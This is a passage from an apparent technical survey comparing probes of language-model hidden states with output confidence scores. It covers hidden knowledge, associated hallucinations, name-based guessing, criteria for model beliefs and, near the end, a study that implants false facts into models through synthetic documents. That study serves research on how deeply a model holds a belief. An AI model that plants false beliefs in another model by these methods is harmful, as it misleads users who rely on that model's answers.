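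Some of the probe's advantage could come from its training on labelled answers, since P(True) and the sequence probability use the model without extra training. In an earlier paper, *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) trained probes on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers on three sets of questions. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT2-XL itself on correct question–answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's answers beat the probe by 6.9% on science questions and by 4.0% on factual claims, while the probe was 1.7% better on yes-or-no questions from web searches.

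Fine-tuning changes the model, so this result doesn't show that the information was in the original output. In the hidden-knowledge study, Gekhman and colleagues compared the probe only with three separate, untrained output scores. A closer comparison would be a small classifier that takes all three scores as inputs and is trained on the same 2,000 questions as the probe. If it matched the probe's K, the probe's advantage would come from its training labels.

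The probe's supervised training does not seriously weaken the claim that the information exists somewhere in the hidden states, because the probe had never seen the test questions. For spouse questions, the researchers also removed people who appeared in both the training and test sets. Supervised training does more to weaken the stronger claim that the model itself computes whether an answer is correct but does not output the result, since the probe may have combined pieces of information that the model never combines.

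#### Cues in the wording of the answer

The probe might also rely on features visible in the text. Villuri and colleagues found this in an experiment where models wrote the logical conclusions themselves and two stronger language models judged them. They trained a classifier on ten visible features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4B model, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden-state probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a reader could spot many failures without following the logic. When the researchers labelled answers by keyword overlap instead, the probe seemed to do well even on new structures, partly because the labels depended on the wording.

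*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in choosing among finished answers. The experiment used a logic task and a model that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. For each of 39 questions, the model's four sampled answers included both right and wrong ones. A probe picked a right answer for 34 of these questions, compared with 23 expected from random choice. But for 34 of the 39 questions, at least one answer was too garbled to read, and for 26, avoiding garbled answers was enough to guarantee a correct choice. In a cleaner set of 32 questions, the probe was right 27 times and a selector that used only surface features was right 24 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

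Names of people and companies contain fewer such cues than written conclusions do, but some remain. In the Volvo example, a rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would score K = 1, because "Volvo" appears in both correct answers and in none of the wrong ones. A shared surname could be a similar cue in questions about spouses. There is no evidence that the probe uses these cues, but the example doesn't rule it out.

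The probe may also have learned that cleanly written names tend to be correct, because of how Gekhman and colleagues collected its training examples. Every correct answer was the model's default answer and matched the reference answer exactly. The wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable words more likely and can produce odd replies. If the probe did learn this cue, it would give higher scores to the reference answers that the researchers added by hand, since those are always cleanly written.

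But a preference for clean names seems unlikely to explain why the probe ranked the right answer first for 9% of questions even though the model had never produced it. Spouse questions had more than 200 distinct candidates on average, and many of the wrong ones were presumably ordinary names. With 200 equally plausible candidates, an uninformative score would rank the right one first 0.5% of the time. Manufacturer questions probably had fewer candidates, so the comparison is rough, but text cues would have to be very informative to account for the whole difference. A classifier that sees only the question and the answer text could measure how much those cues contribute.

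#### Information that belongs to one model

Another way to test for public cues is to probe a different model's hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model given the same question. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On full sets of factual questions, other models' hidden states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models. Models agreed on which factual questions they got right about 80% of the time, so signals that predicted one model's success also helped predict the others'.

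Ashuach and colleagues looked at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its factual answers better than another model's did in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but they had no such advantage in maths. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and increased with depth, which would fit the model retrieving something from its own memory. These results also give some reason to expect that findings from logic tasks won't carry over fully to stored facts.

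The size of the advantage is hard to interpret because, on these questions, the model under test always fails when the other model succeeds. A probe that has partly learned to detect the other model's success will therefore make systematic mistakes, which widens the gap. The result is still evidence that hidden states on factual questions contain something specific to the model. But these probes were given only the question, so the result doesn't show that the hidden states could distinguish "Volvo Buses" from "BMW".

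### Recognising an answer and producing it

Output scores also disagree with each other. In the Volvo example, P(True) for "Volvo Buses" is 0.980, while the probability of producing those words is close to zero. *RankAlign* (2025) measures such differences by correlating a model's score for generating an answer with its score for accepting it. The correlation was 0.764 for Gemma-2-2B on a task about which category a thing belongs to. That is fairly high, but the model could still accept many answers that it rarely gives.

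The difference can arise during training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, by training them only on paraphrased statements. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure and to judge a correct and an incorrect proposal. Every model learned to judge proposals before it could name the cure. For a while, each could recognise the right answer well above chance but hardly ever produced it.

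Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap. Models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented answers, but their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern with real data in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models seemed to need less coverage to recognise share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers than to state them. These results may explain why P(True) beat the sequence probability in the hidden-knowledge study, since facts about obscure authors and record labels may have appeared just often enough in training for a model to recognise them.

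A model can also accept too many answers as correct. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version and continued training, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. Suppose a singer has moved from one record label to another, and only the new label counts as correct. P(True) might be high for both labels, while the sequence probability is higher for the new one. P(True) is therefore not always the better output score, even though it did better in every comparison in the hidden-knowledge study.

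#### The right prompt may bring the answer out

A low output score after one question doesn't mean the answer is inaccessible. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as encoded if the model usually gives it when shown the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. They count it as known only if the model also answers four questions correctly, two in each direction (for example, two asking which band first played at a certain club and two asking where that band first played). GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first.

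Calderon and colleagues, who include Gekhman, Ben-David and Ofek from the hidden-knowledge study, suggest that a suitable prompt may lead a model to state knowledge that seems accessible only through its hidden states. On this view, a probe and an output score disagree partly because the experimenter measured the output after only one question. This fits Kim and Kang's finding that the preceding text strongly affects how well token probabilities rank answers. The article text could also help a model guess, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the context.

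Reasoning before answering can have a similar effect. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning produces correct answers that are practically unreachable without it, even over many attempts. Part of the benefit seems to come from recalling related facts first. The models in the hidden-knowledge study had to answer with only a name, so a correct answer that never appeared in 1,000 attempts might have appeared after some reasoning, without the need for a probe. However, recalling a false fact while reasoning makes a wrong final answer more likely.

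### Which answers they disagree about

The probe does better on average, but it isn't always right when the two scores disagree. Liu and colleagues compared the scores on individual questions, counting a probability above two thirds as confident, and defined several kinds of disagreement. In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In "deception" (their quotation marks), the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In heterogeneity, either the model or the probe is correct while the other is uncertain, so each does better on different questions.

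In one example, the question is whether the musician Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, while the probe gives "yes" a score of only 0.1. That would count as "deception", but such cases were rare on two of the three question sets. Most disagreements occurred where the model or the probe was uncertain. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

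| Method | Yes-or-no search questions | Science questions | Factual claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, output | 61.8 | 76.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT2-XL, probe | 62.9 | 78.8 | 63.5 |
| GPT-J, output | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-J, probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-J, both combined | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

On the first two sets, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions, rather than from a large number of questions that only the probe got right. The two scores also contain partly different information. A weighted average of the two raised GPT-J's accuracy on science questions to 90.5%, two points above the probe alone.

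Only the factual claims produced many cases of "deception", and the models' own answers to those claims were barely better than chance. A model that answers "true" to nearly every claim would also get about half right if true and false claims are equally common. It would look confidently wrong on the false claims even if its logits ranked true claims above false ones quite well. Villuri and colleagues found this pattern in a different model, so a misplaced threshold between "true" and "false" answers may explain many of these apparent deceptions. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each set and suspect that a better one would change the results, especially for the factual claims. GPT2-XL and GPT-J are also much weaker than current models, so the proportions may well be different now.

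A probe may also disagree with the output because it detects something other than a wrong answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong number. Probes detected the altered problems with an AUROC above 0.98, while the best score from the output probabilities reached 0.694. But among the altered problems, the same probes did about as well as chance at predicting which final answers would go wrong because of the change, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53.

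The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the probes had learned to recognise a wrong number in the prompt, and every problem in the second test contained one. The estimates may also be imprecise, since the change lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points in most models. Goel and colleagues claim only that a probe can read the error from the hidden states, not that the model uses this information. When they had the models redo the altered step, the probe flagged an error in 32–39% of cases instead of 96–100%, but accuracy hardly improved, so whatever the probe was detecting was probably not the immediate cause of the wrong answers.

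## False facts that receive high confidence

Probe and output scores can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", and both scores are high. Obama was born in Honolulu, but he spent much of his career in Chicago, and a great deal of text mentions Obama and Chicago together. The model may reach the false answer in nearly the same way as it would reach the true one, in which case there is little difference for either score to reflect.

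### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how these parts produce correct answers in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J.

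Early layers add information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token. In the Obama example, this would include information about the presidency, Honolulu and Chicago. Geva and colleagues read such hidden states through the output matrix, as in the logit lens. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the feed-forward networks in ten early layers cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

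Attention then carries the information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Information about the relation ("was born in the city of") arrives before information about the subject. When the researchers blocked the last token's attention to the subject in consecutive middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%.

Later layers produce the object by picking out the association that fits the relation. For 68% of GPT-2's answers, attention in at least one layer already ranked the final answer above every other token. This step raises the answer's rank a long way, from an average of about 1,000th in the subject's own hidden state.

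None of these steps checks whether the answer is true. If training has linked Obama to Chicago strongly enough, the later layers can produce "Chicago" when asked where he was born, just as they would correctly produce it when asked where he taught law.

### Two kinds of false answer

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. To find out whether models produce false ones the same way, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, put 12,293 queries to each of two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The Obama example comes from this paper, where it is only an illustration. The paper's example of a correct answer from the same link, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also false. The queries themselves asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Cheang and colleagues avoided relations whose answers are easy to guess or can be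 given at different levels of detail, such as a city or a country.

For each wrong answer, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the model's output distribution moved. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original distribution P and the new one Q:

JS(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also used to train the tuned lens. The result is zero if blocking changes nothing. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the first a probability of 0.9. If blocking lowers this to 0.8, the result is about 0.01 (using natural logarithms). If it lowers it to 0.2, the result is about 0.28.

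Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for correct answers as a threshold. They call a wrong answer above it an associated hallucination, meaning a false answer that the model produces through a strong learned link with the subject. They call all other wrong answers unassociated hallucinations. In their example, a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston gives Portland as her birthplace.

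| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated. The shift in output is a matter of degree, so these shares depend on the threshold, and a lower one would give more associated errors. An error just below the average shift for correct answers counts as unassociated, even though many correct answers must also fall below that average. The procedure also doesn't divide correct answers into associated and unassociated, so some of them may be guesses.

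#### Tests that don't use the labelling method

Cheang and colleagues selected associated errors by their heavy dependence on attention to the subject, so finding that dependence in them would prove little. They acknowledge this and offer other evidence. When they corrupted the hidden states at the subject's tokens, or at the last token, the output changed a lot for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors.

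They also compared the lengths of the subject's hidden-state vectors. In LLaMA, the average length for associated errors was close to that for correct answers at every layer. For unassociated errors it was smaller in nearly all layers, by about 5% in layers 10 to 15. Earlier research had found longer vectors for names that are common in the training data, so this difference suggests that the model had learned less about the people in the unassociated errors.

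Another test compared the last token's hidden states in layer 25 using the silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how cleanly two groups separate. It was 0.397 between correct answers and unassociated errors, but only 0.002 between correct answers and associated errors. This test is less independent than the others because the last token gets its information about the subject through the same attention that the researchers blocked to make the labels.

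### How well scores detect each kind of error

Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, then tested them on 200 of each. They repeated this with five random splits. For comparison, they tested the answer's probability, the subject's popularity (monthly Wikipedia page views) and, on a smaller sample, the agreement among five sampled answers. The table gives the AUROC for LLaMA-3-8B.

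| Score | Unassociated errors and correct answers | Associated errors and correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe at the subject | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every score does well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. Page views, used in the popularity row, contain no information about the model, yet they do as well as answer probability in both columns. Results for Mistral were similar. The last-token probe scored 0.92 on unassociated errors and 0.63 on associated ones, and answer probability scored 0.89 and 0.46.

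An AUROC of 0.69 is still clearly better than chance, so the hidden states may contain some information about truth. But the threshold could also explain the result. All associated errors depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so a probe could gain a little by treating unusually strong dependence as a sign of error. The threshold also puts every unassociated error below that average, which makes those errors easier to separate from correct answers.

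These results are compatible with the finding of hidden knowledge, because Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question, while Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions. Cheang and colleagues didn't test P(True) or stated confidence, which might do better or worse. Their results help explain why the probes of Orgad and colleagues had trouble with wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly.

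The two kinds of error also respond differently to training. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to decline questions that had led to unassociated errores while keeping its correct answers. The model then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. That is close to the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. When they fine-tuned it on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of the questions that led to them.

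### The most a recall score can achieve

Associated errors occur mainly with well-known subjects. Cheang and colleagues divided the people in their queries into three groups by popularity. In the least popular group, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, 52% were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors.

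Suppose a score detected perfectly whether the model had recalled an answer, but contained no information about whether the answer was true. Suppose also that the model had recalled all its correct answers. In the most popular group, the score would have to give one value to 66 of every 100 answers, of which 52 are true. The only calibrated value is

52 / (52 + 14) = 52 / 66 ≈ 0.79

The remaining 34 answers are all false and would get a score of 0. This score would have an expected calibration error of 0. Its AUROC would also look good, because each correct answer would score above the 34 unassociated errors and tie with the 14 associated ones:

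AUROC = (34 + ½ · 14) / 48 ≈ 0.85

Someone who needs 95% of the facts they keep to be true could not get there by raising the threshold, because no answer scores above 0.79 and 21% of the answers at that score are false. A researcher who saw only the two earlier results would probably still recommend the score.

The ceiling varies between collections. Over all 12,293 queries, LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and 1,406 associated errors, so the calibrated value would be 0.71. A score calibrated on the whole set would be too low for the most popular subjects, even if it detected recall perfectly.

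These values also depend on the assumption that the model recalled every correct answer. If 10 of the 52 correct answers had been guesses, only 42 of the 56 recalled answers would be true, and the calibrated value would fall to 0.75. The other 44 answers would include 10 true ones and should get about 0.23 instead of 0. Real probes might do better than this hypothetical score, since an AUROC of 0.69 is consistent with some information about truth, but the answer probabilities show no sign of such information.

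### Correct answers without recall

A language model can give correct answers about things it never learned. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) cites an early example from 2020, in which Poerner and colleagues attributed good test results to names that make the answer easy to guess.

The wording of a prompt can have the same effect. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested BERT-large on LAMA, a standard test where a few answers account for many of the facts. They then built a second test with the same relations, but made every answer to a relation equally common. BERT's share of correct answers fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the second test. On the second test, BERT still gave one of its five most frequent predictions for a relation on 52% of the questions on average, although the five most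 common true answers were correct for only 8%.

BERT also made similar predictions when Cao and colleagues hid the subject. In over half of the relations, the correlation between its answers with and without the subject was above 0.6. When the task was to name the place where a person had worked, the prompt "x used to work in y" gave 11% correct answers, while "x was born in y" gave 40%. The second prompt is about birthplace, but the places BERT tends to predict after it happened to match the answers in the test. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing".

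Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, found similar behaviour in three models newer than BERT: GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models. Their main example is a model's prediction that the author Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden. The model may have learned this fact, or it may only have guessed it from her Swedish-sounding name.

To separate these cases, Saynova and colleagues made up people, towns, companies and other subjects that no model could have learned about. They looked for answers that stayed among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings. For GPT-2 XL, they found 1,868 such answers that they could trace to a single cue. The model consistently predicted that the invented Serok Nuvrome was a citizen of Ukraine, apparently because of the name. It predicted Canada for Balo Windhair, an answer it also favours when the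 sentence begins with just "He" or "She". In other cases, it seemed to confuse an invented person with a real one, such as when it connected "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy.

Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 correct answers from GPT-2 XL that other researchers had treated as recalled facts. For 510 of these, the name or the prompt could have given the answer away, while 478 looked like real recall. Some of the 510 may also have been recalled, since a model can have stored Astrid Lindgren's birthplace even though her name gives it away. Some of the 478 may not have been, since the researchers admit that their filters miss some cues.

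Geva and colleagues appear to have used the same 1,209 answers for GPT-2, so their account may not describe recall. Saynova and colleagues nevertheless largely confirmed the account. When they blocked attention to the subject, the probability of the answer fell by about 80% for facts the model had probably recalled, by 40% for answers that appeared under only one wording, and hardly at all for the invented subjects.

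The 40% drop is a reason for caution about the labels Cheang and colleagues used. A model can depend on the subject's name without recalling anything about the person. For example, a Russian patronymic is formed from the father's first name, so blocking attention to it could change the answer to a question about the father.

A single confidence score cannot always show both how likely an answer is to be correct and whether the model recalled it. If 90% of people with Swedish-sounding names were born in Sweden, a model that had learned nothing about any of them could guess "Sweden" from the name, and 0.9 would be a well-calibrated score for each guess. A score that detected recall would be low for all of these guesses, and would underestimate how likely they are to be correct.

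### Comparing answers with the training data

Page views are only a rough guide to what was in a model's training data. *LUMOS* checks the training data directly by using OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. The researchers had another model write questions with four options from passages in that data. They also collected questions about events after 25 March 2025, whose answers could not have been in the data. For their main comparison, they kept only the new questions that models of all three sizes got wrong in all 11 attempts when the options were not shown. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

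| Questions | Accuracy | Replies giving the most common answer | Average probe score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, web pages | 80.2% | 89.7% | 0.78 |
| Seen, academic papers | 83.0% | 94.7% | 0.71 |
| New current events, filtered | 43.8% | 79.8% | 0.51 |
| New current events, unfiltered | 60.5% | 85.4% | 0.83 |

A model can pick the right answer without recalling the fact. The model tested had never answered any of the filtered questions correctly unaided, yet it picked the right option 43.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The options presumably helped it guess. It gave its most common answer in about 80% of replies, so using this consistency as a confidence score would overstate its accuracy by 36 percentage points on these questions, compared with about 10 on the facts from web pages.

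The filter makes the contrast between seen and new facts look larger than it is. Without it, accuracy on current events was 60.5%, probably because the model could answer some of the questions from earlier knowledge. The average probe score on these unfiltered questions was higher than for either group of facts from the training data, so a high probe score isn't evidence that the model has seen a fact.

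The filter has a similar effect on self-assessment. The largest model correctly judged whether its own answers were right 84% of the time on academic facts, 64–67% of the time on the unfiltered questions, and only 53–55% of the time on the filtered new questions. On the filtered questions, it would have done slightly better by calling every answer wrong.

The best-known finding in *LUMOS* concerns facts about rare subjects, which appear exactly once in the training data. *LUMOS* reports that the smallest model encodes these facts with a "separability" of 84% but answers only 54% of the questions correctly, and concludes that the model knows many facts it fails to express. But the 84% is an average probe score, which can't be compared with the percentage of questions answered correctly.

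The 54% also includes lucky guesses. If the model either knows a fact or chooses at random among four options, the share it knows, k, satisfies

k + (1 − k) · 0.25 = 0.54

so k is about 0.38. The remaining 15 or 16 percentage points come from guessing, which is more than a quarter of all correct answers about rare subjects. For common subjects, with an accuracy of 87%, guesses make up only about 5% of correct answers. Models do not guess completely at random, so these are rough estimates, but they show why a correct answer is weaker evidence of knowledge for an obscure subject than for a famous one.

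Reasoning before answering seemed to raise confidence without improving accuracy. On one set of new questions, the smallest model's average length-normalised probability for the right answer rose from 0.28 to 0.53, while accuracy fell from 34% to 32%. The researchers interpret this as inflated confidence. Their description suggests the calculation may also include the reasoning tokens, which are often easy to predict and could account for much of the increase.

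### What a high score on a false fact can get right

A score of 0.9 for Chicago is wrong if it is meant to show how likely Obama is to have been born there, but it could be accurate as an estimate of how likely the model is to give that answer. Cheang and colleagues found that when the model makes an associated error, its probability is concentrated on a few answers, much as it is when the model answers correctly. Agreement among repeated answers also only weakly distinguished these errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.62.

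The score might also accurately reflect the model's commitment. A strong link between Obama and Chicago could lead the model to answer "Illinois" when asked which state he was born in. But the model might also associate Obama with Chicago in nearly every context and still answer "Hawaii." Cheang and colleagues used a single wording for each relation and did not challenge the answers, so their results leave both possibilities open.

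A high score on a correct answer can also be misleading, because the answer may be a guess based on the name. A model could give a high score to Astrid Lindgren's birth in Sweden and still give the same answer for anyone with a similar name. Rewording the question might not reveal this, since GPT-2 XL's answers stayed the same even for people who don't exist. A better test would be to ask about something the name doesn't give away, such as the town where she grew up.

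## Testing whether a score reflects what the model is committed to

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model read a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then rated its confidence in that answer. Linear probes could predict the rating from hidden states at many tokens. The researchers then changed the hidden states to find out which ones affected the rating.

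The first tool was steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a hidden state while the model runs. The vector pointed from low-confidence cases towards high-confidence ones. Adding it at the line break after the answer raised the confidence rating, and adding the opposite vector lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the next token had no effect, although a probe could predict the rating there too.

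The hidden state at the line break might represent the content of the answer rather than the model's confidence in it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues copied this hidden state from one question to another. Copying it from a low-confidence question lowered the rating on a high-confidence question more than copying it from one with equally high confidence did. This is good evidence that the line break carries confidence information that the model uses. A probe at the next token would still look useful, but the information at that token doesn't affect the rating.

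Stated confidence was also largely separate from token probabilities. Six measures computed from the answer's probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in the ratings, and steering at the token where the model starts its answer didn't change the ratings. So evidence that one kind of score reflects commitment doesn't show that the other does. A rating is also just another output, so a model could lower its rating and still give the same answer when someone disputes it.

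### Four criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating something inside a model as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a varying degree. All four can be turned into tests of a probe that gives a score of 0.9 to the claim that Vannevar Bush was born in Everett.

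Accuracy requires the probe to be right about facts that the model ought to know. One fact can't show this, so the test also needs easy facts of the same kind, such as the birthplaces of very famous people. Herrmann and Levinstein don't require the probe to be right about everything, since a model may have false beliefs. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before harder ones like monetary policy.

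A probe can pass this test by detecting something other than truth, such as whether a statement is both true and easy to verify online, because the two coincide on almost any set of settled facts. Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on sentences without negations. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included sentences with "not", even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

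Coherence requires the scores of logically related statements to be consistent. If "Vannevar Bush was born in Everett" gets 0.9, then "Everett is the birthplace of Vannevar Bush" should also get about 0.9, and "Vannevar Bush was not born in Everett" about 0.1. "Vannevar Bush was born in Everett and became an engineer" should get no more than 0.9. This test requires no labels, but a probe for what most people believe could also pass it. The label-free probes that Burns and colleagues proposed have this weakness.

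Uniformity requires the same probe to work across subjects. For Everett, one would train the probe on facts about cities or companies and check that it still gives sensible scores to birthplaces. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion partly serves the researcher's convenience, since a model could track truth piecemeal, in a way no single probe can detect. They also cite some evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found different directions for truth in positive and negated statements about cities. But uniformity alone proves little, because a probe that detects a subject's fame might work equally well for people, cities and companies.

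The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces text. Marks and Tegmark tested this by shifting hidden states from "true" towards "false" and measuring whether the model's verdicts changed. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a more demanding test, in which the experimenter shifts the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and someone asks the model what to take out in the rain. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the representation affects more than its verdicts on statements.

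Showing that the model uses a direction isn't enough either, because a direction that only makes the word "True" more likely would change the verdicts without representing anything about Everett. It is also hard to say in advance how a belief should affect the output, because a model that tries to deceive relies on true beliefs as much as an honest one does.

### Belief without an internal representation

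On many accounts of belief, we can tell what a system believes from its behavior, without examining its internals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief if ascribing the belief to it reliably predicts what it does. Decision theorists can infer a person's beliefs from their choices. Someone who would rather get a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely.

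Payments can even reveal a degree of belief. Suppose a person who is 70% sure of a claim reports a confidence of x, and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. On average they expect

1 − 0.7(1 − x)² − 0.3x²

which is highest at x = 0.7, so they earn most by reporting what they believe.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that this works for people but doubt that it works for language models, which can't receive the money and may have no stable preferences. They also argue that behavioural evidence about models is limited, while their internals are fully open to inspection. However, the internals are fully open only in models with public weights, and the claim that behavioural evidence is limited has become less convincing as researchers have given models a wider range of tasks, such as writing software with tools.

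Commitment is defined by behaviour, so one could show that a model is committed to Everett without a probe. Internal evidence is needed to show that a particular probe score measures something the model relies on when it keeps to its answer.

### Why implanted falsehoods help

Ordinary facts are a poor test of whether a score measures commitment, because models usually hold true facts more firmly than false ones. Suppose a model has given 60 true facts and 40 false ones. After a challenge, it keeps 54 of the true facts and 10 of the false ones. Now take a score that detects truth perfectly, giving every true fact 1 and every false fact 0, and use AUROC to measure how well it separates the 64 facts that the model kept from the 36 it abandoned:

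AUROC = (54 · 30 + ½ · (54 · 6 + 10 · 30)) / (64 · 36) ≈ 0.84

This score contains no information about commitment beyond what follows from truth. All scores are equal within the true facts and within the false ones, so the AUROC in each group is 0.5. The score would still look like a good measure of commitment if true and false facts were evaluated together.

The remedy is to compare claims with the same truth value, which requires false claims that the model holds firmly. Associated hallucinations may be natural examples, but nobody controls how firmly a model holds them. Researchers can also create firmly held falsehoods through training. For example, if a model is trained to treat 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes (it is usually 350°F), that claim should get a high commitment score and a low truth score.

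In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts fell into four classes of plausibility. Some were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS. Some were about earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a rival league. Some were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, and some were blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

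The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact:

- Prompting, for which another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions and the researchers kept the most effective.
- AlphaEdit, a method that changes the model's weights directly to replace one association with another.
- Training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks from a world where the fact is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

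#### Related questions and challenges

To test whether the models used a fact beyond answering direct questions about it, Slocum and colleagues gave them tasks that depended on it. For the cake fact, these included writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompted models and those trained on documents generally used the false fact, though less so for the blatant falsehoods. Directly edited models mostly did not use it.

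The two successful methods, prompting and training on documents, gave different results when the models were challenged. The researchers told the models that they had been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often stopped asserting the fact, while models trained on documents usually kept asserting it, and some argued that the second model should accept it. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made little difference. The model switched between accepting and rejecting the fact within a line of reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

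The judge skipped ambiguous replies, so the results cover only cases where a model took a clear position. On open questions about the most recent events, the original model declined to answer about half the time and the trained model about 20% of the time. Training therefore also made the model more likely to answer, which the published rates don't reflect.

Models that Slocum and colleagues trained on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions about as well as those trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to apply the fact. Stable answers to direct questions can therefore overstate commitment. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so averaging such results into one number makes little sense.

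Output scores also partly predicted how deeply the model would adopt an implanted fact. Before implanting any facts, the researchers recorded the probability that the original model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 facts, this probability predicted how well later training on documents implanted the fact, with r² values near 0.6 on most tests. The model's own rating of a fact's plausibility was a weaker predictor.

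#### Implanted facts under a probe

Slocum and colleagues then trained a standard truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted facts. They counted a success when the probe classified the false claim as true and the original claim as false. Both prompting and training on documents succeeded for most facts outside the blatant class.

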